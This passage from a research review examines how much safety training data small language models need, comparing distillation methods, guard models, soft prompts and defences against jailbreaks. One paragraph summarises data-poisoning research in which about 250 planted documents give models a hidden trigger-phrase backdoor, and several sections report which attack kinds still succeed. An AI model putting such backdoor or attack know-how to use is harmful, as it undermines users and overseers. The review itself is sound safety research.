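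Mixing in general data erased between half and five sixths of the improvement on WildJailbreak for Mistral and Llama, but the attack success rate on two other sets of disguised requests stayed at about 5 percent or lower. The training method also matters, since training a small set of added parameters on the 4,000 safety examples alone avoided most of the trade-off.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also mixed general preference data into their safety pairs, in several proportions. Every mixture gave a less safe model at every size they tested, even when they compared mixtures with the same number of safety pairs. They advise developers not to mix the two, but the evidence doesn't fully support this advice because they did not report over-refusal for the mixtures. The general data may have restored some willingness to answer both harmless and harmful requests.

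The order of training matters as well. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 5,406 filtered pairs, then on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The second stage raised its ASR from 0.3 to 17.0 percent for one kind of disguise and from 1.3 to 41.0 percent for another, but lowered its over-refusal rate from 69 to 32 percent. The sum of the two error rates fell from about 70 to 49 with the first disguise and rose slightly, from 71 to 73, with the second. The later training made the model more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, without clearly making it worse at telling them apart.

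### The same safety data at different sizes

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data relative to helpfulness data, and that it was harder to balance unsafe answers against needless refusals in these models. Meta therefore used a different mix for each size. This is the most direct statement that the right proportion of safety data depends on model size, but it comes from comparing models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta doesn't give the proportions it used.

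Guan and colleagues used the same 5,406 pairs on three models, one of them small:

| Model | ASR, first disguise | ASR, second disguise | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9% → 0.3% | 83.3% → 1.3% | 47.6% → 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 0.0% | 16.6% → 0.0% | 10.8% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.7% → 4.8% | 23.3% → 6.7% | 3.2% → 5.2% |

The small model needed no more data than the others to reach a low attack success rate, and it needed only about half as many updates because its batches were larger. But it was the only model whose over-refusal rose sharply, and it ended up refusing more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model stopped carrying out disguised requests and became slightly less likely to refuse harmless ones.

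This result fits the ability view, which predicts that extra safety data would mostly make a small model more reluctant. It isn't conclusive, because the small model already refused almost half of the harmless prompts before this training, and the pairs were not designed to correct that. Li and colleagues reduced over-refusal in their larger model by adding suitable harmless examples, and the same might work at 1.5 billion parameters. A greater need for such examples could also explain Meta's finding. If a small model needs more harmless examples that look harmful, and a developer counts those as safety data, the model needs a larger share of safety data even though it needs no more refusals.

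Ai2's Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models allow a nearly controlled comparison by size. Ai2 trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3 on the same supervised mix of about 940,000 examples, of which about 111,000 (12 percent) came from datasets about safety and declining requests. The two models scored within about 3 points of each other on Ai2's average of several safety tests, which suggests that size adds little to safety above 8 billion parameters when safety data are plentiful. OLMo 2 extends a similar recipe down to 1 billion parameters, but its versions also differ in pre-training. Because Ai2 used much the same safety data at each size, these comparisons can show how models respond to that amount of data but can't establish how much each size needs.

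### Poisoned documents and safety in pre-training

One argument for fixed counts comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training data. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 such documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a hidden flaw. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the harmful documents made up a far smaller share of its data, but they worked about as well.

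The result shows that a tiny share of the data can matter, but it may not mean that a few thousand good documents would survive as much dilution as a few hundred bad ones did. The flaw appeared only when the text contained a particular rare phrase, and no clean document taught the model to respond to that phrase differently, so *h* in the calculation above was close to zero. Harmful requests, however, look much like ordinary ones, and every capability example trains the model to do as it is told. A developer also needs the model to judge requests it has never seen, while an attacker needs it to learn only one narrow response. The studies by Mou and colleagues and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, in which general data did weaken refusals, are closer to the developer's problem.

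Safety Pretraining, a 2025 project led by Pratyush Maini, avoided the dilution problem by building caution into pre-training. The researchers filtered the text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrote harmful material with added context, included examples of refusal and marked harmful passages. The attack success rate fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent without a loss on general tests. This is encouraging for small models, but it's hard to estimate from it how much safety data they need, because the safety data were no longer a separate set of examples that a developer could count.

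### Choosing a rule

A fixed number of safety examples is the easiest rule to apply, and it suits a final stage of training devoted to safety. Returns in that stage often diminish after one or two thousand good examples, and Li and colleagues needed only about one GPU-hour to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,400. *EASE* (2025), a safety method for small models, uses 10,000 harmful requests in its first phase and 1,000 in its second. A fixed number becomes unreliable if someone later trains the model on more capability data, as customers often do.

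A fixed share of safety data makes more sense when a developer mixes it with general data, because the general data then weaken the safety examples. *Equilibrate RLHF* recommends proportions for three kinds of harmful request, which total about 5 to 8 safety examples for every 100 general ones. That is 2,400 to 4,000 beside 50,000 general examples, but 48,000 to 80,000 beside a million, and at around 50,000 pairs Llama-3.1-8B refused most of the hardest harmless prompts. A large safety set also tends to be repetitive because, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues observe, the number of fundamentally different harmful requests is limited and refusals sound alike.

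Developers can decide how much safety data to use by measuring a model's failures instead of guessing. Meta did this with Llama 2 by repeatedly asking experts to attack the model and adding what they found to its training data. Over several rounds, successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Using the same approach with Llama 3, Meta found that some languages needed more safety data of their own, while others benefited from what the model had learned elsewhere. A fixed share for all languages would not have accounted for these differences.

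The drawback is the amount of labor, since more than 350 people took part in Meta's tests of Llama 2. As with Phi-3, the process may fix only the failures that testers found, so the developer needs fresh prompts for the final check. The target must also include a limit on over-refusal, which rose sharply in Qwen2.5-1.5B as its attack success rate fell.

The evidence best supports starting a small model with one or two thousand carefully chosen safety examples, about half of them harmless requests that look harmful, and then adding whichever kind testing shows is lacking. The starting number should probably be higher if the developer mixes these examples with a large amount of capability data or expects further training, but the experiments give no reliable way to calculate how much higher.

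The evidence above concerns refusal, and there is much less on how many examples teach a model to abstain or to state its confidence honestly. Neither a number of examples nor a share of the training data would carry over easily from one model to another, because the right examples depend on what each model knows, and the developer has to choose or relabel them for each one. It is therefore natural to base the amount of abstention data on the model's measured failures, even if the developer sets the amount of refusal data differently.

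### The missing experiment

No study described here has varied model size, capability data and safety data together in small models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues came closest, but their smallest model had 7 billion parameters. They also trained the large models with a learning rate ten times that of the small ones.

A better experiment could use three sizes from Ai2's Olmicro family and an 8-billion-parameter model built in the same way. Researchers would train each on 10,000, 100,000 and a million capability examples, combined with 0, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 safety examples. That makes 72 combinations, or 216 runs if each is run three times. Half of the safety examples should be harmless requests that look harmful. In extra runs, researchers would repeat the small safety sets until the model had received as many updates from them as it would from the large ones. They would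 also compare mixing the two kinds of data with training on them in sequence.

For every run, the researchers would measure general ability, ASR on plain and disguised requests, and over-refusal on harmless requests in the same disguises. They could then find the smallest safety set that keeps both error rates below 10 percent, and fit a line for each model size:

$$S^{*} = a + bC$$

If *b* is near zero, a fixed count is enough. If *b* is large and *a* is small, developers should keep a fixed share. If either number is clearly higher for the smaller models, those models need more safety data than larger ones trained on the same capability data. If no amount of safety data brought a 300-million-parameter model below both limits, while 3,000 examples were enough at 8 billion, that would be strong evidence for the ability view and a reason to rely on outside safeguards for the smallest models.

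A second version of the experiment would replace the refusals with abstentions based on each model's own mistakes, and would measure AUROC (the separation between right and wrong answers) instead of attack success rate. The largest runs would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Li and colleagues estimate that training an 8-billion-parameter model with one established recipe, WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples plus a general dataset, takes 289 GPU-hours. Most of the proposed runs would use smaller models and less data.

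## Safety training designed for small models, and safeguards outside them

However well a developer chooses the number of safety examples, training on them can cost a small model abilities it can't easily spare. Researchers call this cost the safety tax. An older name is alignment tax, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. If *J* is a model's score on reasoning tests, *θ*<sub>0</sub> its parameters before safety training and *θ* its parameters afterwards, the definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) amounts to

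$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

A model that falls from 60 to 55 percent has paid 5 points, and one that improves has paid nothing.

The effect got its name from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reported experiments on models with 32 billion parameters. Training one model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with brief refusals cut its harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 percent. It also cut the model's average on three reasoning tests from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent it had scored before it learned to reason at length. When the refusals instead contained long written reasoning, the average fell only to 56.3 percent, but 30.8 percent of answers were still harmful. Every brief refusal came with the same short piece of reasoning, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early on mathematics problems too.

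### Why copied refusals cost ability

Safety training can weaken reasoning more in small models. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 models on SafeChain, a public dataset of a much larger DeepSeek model's replies to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows average reasoning scores and the share of harmful replies to StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Reasoning, before → after | Harmful replies, before → after |
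|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0% → 39.9% | 66.5% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9% → 60.9% | 36.1% → 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% → 73.9% | 8.3% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1% → 78.7% | 4.5% → 39.0% |

The smallest model lost about 5 points and the largest lost none. All four models also became less safe on this test, although results on two other sets of harmful requests were mixed.

One likely cause is that the teacher's replies don't resemble the student's own. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For Qwen3-1.7B, safety examples from another larger teacher had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for safety replies the model had written itself. The model therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 14 percent in the teacher's text and 65 percent in its own. Raising the probability of unlikely text takes larger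 changes to the parameters, which also hold the model's skill at mathematics.

A small teacher model can also cause this problem. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety replies from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The two models are about the same size but reason in different styles.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a model's own safe replies are the closest safe target for it. Let *p* be the student's distribution over replies to a request, α the share of those replies that a safety filter accepts, and *p*<sup>+</sup> the same distribution restricted to accepted replies. For any distribution *r* of accepted replies,

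$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

If the student replies safely 20 percent of the time, −log α is 1.61, so every safe target is at least that far from the student. The other term is zero only when *r* equals *p*<sup>+</sup>, so a teacher whose safe replies are distributed differently from the student's always adds to the distance. A small distance doesn't guarantee that the student keeps its abilities, but it removes one reason it might lose them.

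Their method, ThinkSafe, follows from this result. They tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the replies that a guard model accepts, and train the model on them with the instruction removed. For harmless requests, they train it on its ordinary replies. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score fell by only 1 point, while the average of its harmful-reply and over-refusal rates fell from 48.2 to 29.7 percent.

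### Scoring the model's own replies

Erichson and Dong, working with Yu Fu and four others, argue that ThinkSafe still pays an avoidable tax because it trains on finished replies. Their method, OPSA, applies on-policy distillation to safety:

1. The model being trained, the student, receives a harmful or harmless request and writes its own reply, with no special instruction.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the same request with an instruction in front. For a harmful request the instruction is to refuse, and for a harmless one it is to answer helpfully.
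3. At each token of the student's reply, the training code compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.
4. It adjusts the student to reduce the difference, using an equal mix of forward and reverse KL divergence.

The student is never given the instruction, so it has to learn to behave as if it had been. Most of the correction is at the start of the reply. On 500 harmful requests to Qwen3-0.6B, the gap between the untrained model and the instructed teacher was largest in the first 10 tokens and had faded by about the thirtieth. Training on complete replies gives every token the same weight, so much of the training goes to tokens that come after the reply has begun to comply or refuse.

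The wording of the refusal instruction matters a great deal. Erichson and Dong generated 30 candidates and gave each a teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which it changed the frozen model's reply from unsafe to safe:

$$\text{TFR}(c) = \frac{\text{requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ and safely with } c}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

For Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction had a flip rate of 11 percent and the best had a flip rate of 77.5 percent. Among the three instructions used for training, a higher flip rate always led to fewer harmful replies from the student.

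They tested the full method on five reasoning models, training each on about 40,000 prompts, and compared it with ThinkSafe using the same source of prompts. Each cell gives results before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA. Ability is the average score on five tests in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Harmful replies (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Ability (%) | Gain in safety score over ThinkSafe |
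|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 | 5.49 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 | 8.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 | 0.30 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 | 2.32 |

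The safety score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful replies and two for refusals of harmless requests. The score rose most at 1.5 and 0.6 billion parameters. About three fifths of the gain at 0.6 billion came from refusing fewer harmless requests. At 1.7 billion, OPSA caused more over-refusal than ThinkSafe, and the model refused 20.8 percent of the harmless prompts in one test.

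That test, WildBenign, takes its harmless prompts from the same collection as WildJailbreak's disguised harmful ones, so the two together give a fair measure of judgement. Before training, the error rates on the two tests added up to 51 to 53 percent in all three small models. After OPSA they added up to 30 to 34 percent, while ThinkSafe left the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly worse than it started, at 56 percent. Small models can therefore learn to judge requests better, rather than just refuse more of them. But the 8-billion-parameter models did better, at 14 and 21 percent after OPSA, so size still seems to matter.

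The loss in ability was 3.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters, half the loss with ThinkSafe, and close to zero in the two other small models. Some of the ability scores are questionable. Qwen3-8B's score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 82.9 to 93.3 percent after safety training, and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have favored models that had learned to write shorter answers. The comparison may also be unfair to ThinkSafe, because Erichson and Dong updated every parameter, whereas Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and saw a much smaller loss in ability.

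Lee and colleagues had tried a similar on-policy method on Qwen3-0.6B. It was slightly safer than ThinkSafe and scored 45.7 percent on reasoning, compared with 44.0 percent for ThinkSafe, but training took 37.2 hours instead of about 3. They used a simpler refusal instruction and gave the teacher no instruction for harmless requests, which may explain why their gain was smaller.

Erichson and Dong also varied the amount of data for the two smallest models. With a tenth of the prompts, OPSA still beat ThinkSafe by 8.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 5.5 at 1.5 billion. In another test they used 8 to 128 harmful prompts with one to ten times as many harmless ones, and OPSA won 46 of 48 comparisons. They describe the method as insensitive to the size and mix of the data, but these tests mainly show that its lead over ThinkSafe depends little on them.

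Their other results suggest that the data still matter for judgement. With only 96 harmful prompts and the best instruction, Qwen3-0.6B's error rates on WildJailbreak and WildBenign added up to about 51 percent on average, hardly better than before training. The refusal rate on harmless prompts varied widely with the number of harmless examples. A hundred harmful prompts may be enough to make a very small model refuse more often, but it seems to need many more to learn which disguised requests are harmful.

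Against four kinds of attack that adapt to the model or try many variations, OPSA had a lower average attack success rate (ASR) than ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 comparisons. It did best against attacks on the opening of the reply, the part its training focuses on, and worst when another model kept revising the request. When attackers had 339 attempts at each of 159 harmful tasks, at least one attempt still succeeded on 96 percent of the tasks for Qwen3-0.6B, even though the average attempt succeeded only 10 percent of the time.

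### Is the caution already there?

An instruction adds no knowledge to a model's parameters. If it turns most of a small model's harmful replies into refusals, the model must already have been able to refuse, even though it usually didn't. Erichson and Dong describe this as activating latent safety reasoning. Developers should need less data to bring out this existing behavior than to teach a new one.

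High flip rates show that small models can refuse, but those rates alone don't show whether the models can judge when to do so. The best instruction states that the request is harmful and that refusing is the only allowed action. A model that can't recognize harmful requests could still follow that instruction, and it would also refuse a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe, if the same instruction came first.

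A general reminder to behave responsibly is a better test, because it doesn't reveal whether the request is harmful. When Wang and colleagues tried this on their 59 small models, the reminder cut the attack success rate in the already more robust families to between 54 and 86 percent of its original value. It did little for the weaker families, and in one of them the rate rose slightly. Some small models evidently have caution they don't normally use, probably those whose developers trained it in, and a reminder brings out only part of it. Lee and colleagues accept that their method depends on earlier safety training, and Erichson and Dong accept the same about theirs.

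The improvement in judgement after OPSA is stronger evidence, since the trained model no longer gets any instruction. But during training it saw thousands of requests that the researchers had labeled as harmful or harmless, so it may have learned some of the distinction then.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) elicits refusals without any instruction. It adds a "refusal direction" to the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, which makes the copy refuse everything, and uses that copy as the teacher. It then trains the student on 100 harmful requests, scoring only the 50 tokens most associated with refusal. Qwen3-4B's average ASR fell from 2.9 to 0.9 percent and Llama-3.2-3B's from 5.3 to 4.1 percent, and neither lost more than 0.8 points of general ability. Both models were already fairly safe, which left little room for improvement. The seven safety tests also contain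 only harmful requests, which is an important omission because the teacher refuses harmless ones too.

### Reasoning only about suspicious requests

In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about safety before it answers. It tends to do this for every request, including harmless ones, and the extra computation matters on a phone. *EASE* is designed to keep the benefit of this reasoning with less computation. It used three student models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and a distilled DeepSeek teacher with 14 billion.

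In the first phase, the student learns from the teacher's written reasoning about harmful requests. The developers then identify disguised requests that the student failed to refuse before this training. They retrain it to reason about 1,500 of those, and to respond directly to 1,000 plainly harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary ones. Smaller reasoning models worked better than larger ones as teachers for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, but a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak and sometimes wrote harmful replies.

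The headline results are a reduction in ASR of up to 17 percent and in computation of up to 90 percent. The two figures use different comparisons, which are easiest to see in the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Training | ASR, harmful requests from real chats | Tokens per answer, common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 40.3% | 27 |
| Refusal training | 26.1% | 29 |
| Deliberative alignment | 21.9% | 340 |
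| EASE | 8.4% | 33 |

The 17 percent figure is a difference in percentage points between EASE and training on direct refusals to the same harmful requests. The 90 percent figure is the reduction in tokens compared with deliberative alignment. EASE wrote slightly more tokens here than the original small model. Its savings over deliberative alignment were smaller on other tasks, at 15 to 33 percent on school mathematics.

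EASE students reasoned on none of the general test questions but on roughly 80 percent of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. Their scores fell by at most about 1 point on any of three general tests, while refusal training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's mathematics score by 4 points. But the main experiments include no harmless requests that look suspicious. The extra reasoning should help with such requests by letting the model take a second look and then answer.

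### Guard models and a cheaper substitute

When a guard model such as Llama Guard finds a reply unsafe, the system shows a standard refusal instead. The main model keeps all its abilities, so there is no safety tax in the usual sense, but running the guard takes extra memory and time. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) measured both for four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

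A guard with 1 billion parameters increased the system's memory requirement by 30 to 100 percent. It also increased the computation per token by 114 percent for the smallest model and 39 percent for the largest. The guard has to process the whole reply before the user sees any of it, so the user also waits longer for the first word.

Alfarra and colleagues' substitute, which uses fewer computing resources, is a soft prompt, a set of 100 learned vectors that the software places before the user's request. The model processes them like words, though they don't correspond to actual words, and its own parameters don't change. To train the vectors, the researchers had the model answer 10,000 requests and used the guard to classify the answers. Training then pushed the model with the soft prompt to repeat the answers the guard accepted and to replace those it rejected with the standard refusal.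 The vectors added less than 1 percent to memory and about 10 percent to computation.

The soft prompt raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests by 20 percent for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The size of such gains depends on which model judges the replies. Llama Guard, from the same family as the guard used in training, rated 71 percent of the 1-billion-parameter Llama's original replies as safe, while IBM's Granite Guardian rated 92 percent as safe. With the soft prompt, the share Granite Guardian rated as safe rose only to 98 percent.

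Alfarra and colleagues also counted refusals of 2,000 safe requests. The 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 27 percent on its own and 36 percent with the guard. With the soft prompt, it refused 36 percent or 85 percent, depending on which mathematical distance training minimized. The version that refused 36 percent used total variation distance, which limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two systems. If the distance for a request is 0.05, the probability of a safe reply differs by at most 5 percentage points. That 5-point limit is not guaranteed for new requests on which the distance is larger.

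An instruction-following test barely revealed the problem with the worse version, which was trained with KL divergence. On a Snapdragon phone, that version scored 67.7 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the original model. It lost more on school mathematics, scoring 45.1 percent against the original's 52.5 percent. The better version scored 65.4 percent on instructions and 48.5 percent on mathematics, both below the original, so soft prompts themselves reduce performance.

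### How well defences hold up

Wang and colleagues tested five defences, four of them on all 59 small models against 11 kinds of attack.

| Defence | Effect on ASR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Close to zero for attacks containing such text | Almost no effect on attacks in natural language |
| 1-billion-parameter guard that checks the request | About half the original rate for most attacks | Only 2 percent lower for one advanced attack |
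| Splitting the request into different tokens | About 20 percent for most attacks | Can also garble harmless requests |
| Safety reminder | At most 16 percent lower | Little help to models with weak safety training |
| Adversarial training, three models | From 58 to 10 percent on average | Almost no effect on an attack spread over several turns |

The first four work on the text of a single request, and none worked consistently across models and attacks. Splitting the request differently seems effective partly because it confuses the model. One model misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant reply. Someone asking how to report identity theft could also get an irrelevant reply.

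Adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse attacks designed to defeat it, gave the largest improvement. It worked best against attacks similar to the one used in training. Two attacks that rely on persuasive or natural language still succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Attacks that start with a harmless conversation and gradually make it harmful succeeded about as often as before.

Guard models did much better in tests by Alfarra and colleagues, where a guard raised the smallest Llama's share of safe replies from 71 to 99 percent. Their guard checked the reply as well as the request, and a harmful reply may be easy to recognize even when the request is well disguised. But their attacks were mostly simpler, and the model that judged the replies was a larger version of the guard, so the two probably missed some of the same harmful replies.

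Safeguards that work together need to share information. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a system for small models that screens each request, chooses a policy for handling it, looks for supporting documents and checks the reply before release. When the final check no longer had access to the documents, its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent, although every component was still running.

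### Passing questions to a larger model

A filter for dangerous content won't notice that a polite answer gives the wrong date. For honest mistakes, a developer can instead have the small model pass uncertain questions to a larger one. If the small model passes on a share *d* of questions and is right on a share *a*<sub>k</sub> of those it keeps, and the larger model is right on a share *a*<sub>L</sub> of those it receives, the system's accuracy is

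$$A = (1-d)\,a_k + d\,a_L$$

Suppose a small model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and hands 40 of the 100 to a larger model, which answers 90 percent of whatever it receives correctly. If the small model chooses the 40 at random, it gets 36 of its remaining 60 right, the larger model gets another 36 right, and the system scores 72. If it hands over exactly the 40 it would have got wrong, it gets all of its remaining 60 right, and the system scores 96 with the larger model still answering only 40 questions.

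Most of the benefit therefore depends on how well the small model's confidence ranks its answers from most to least likely to be correct. Training the model on its own success rate can improve this ranking, but rescaling its confidence can't.

Having a small model pass questions to another machine when it is uncertain of the answer is less suited to refusal, because the model may be confident about how to carry out a harmful request. The developer would need a separate signal for risk, which brings back the problem of recognizing disguised requests. Passing questions on also requires a connection and sends the user's text to another machine, which gives up offline use and privacy, two of the main reasons for running a model on a phone.

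### When outside safeguards can replace caution

A guard works best on top of a model that already refuses most harmful requests. If it misses a share *m* of the harmful replies, the whole system's ASR is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{system}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{model}} \times m$$

If a guard misses half of the attacks that get past the model, adding it lowers the ASR from 40 percent to 20 percent, or from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. In practice, the guard's miss rate, *m*, may be higher with a safer model, because the requests that still get past that model are likely to be the best disguised. Adding a guard also increases needless refusals, because either the model or the guard can block a request.

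Safeguards outside the model can provide most of the protection when a developer controls the whole system and the task is narrow. For a model that only reformats addresses, a short program can reject anything that isn't an address. A system that answers only from a company's documents can check each reply against them, which catches some confident errors that the model would not have flagged. A hosted chatbot is harder to protect because it accepts any request, but its operator can run a large guard model and correct failures as they appear.

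Developers can't rely on these safeguards when people download an open model and run it offline. Users can switch off a guard or soft prompt even if it comes with the download. Offline misuse is also hard to trace, so a safeguard's failure may go unnoticed.

Caution trained into a model's parameters mainly protects people who aren't trying to remove it, such as a teenager who asks a homework app about something dangerous or a patient who believes a made-up dose. A developer who releases a model for offline use can't count on anyone else to protect these users.
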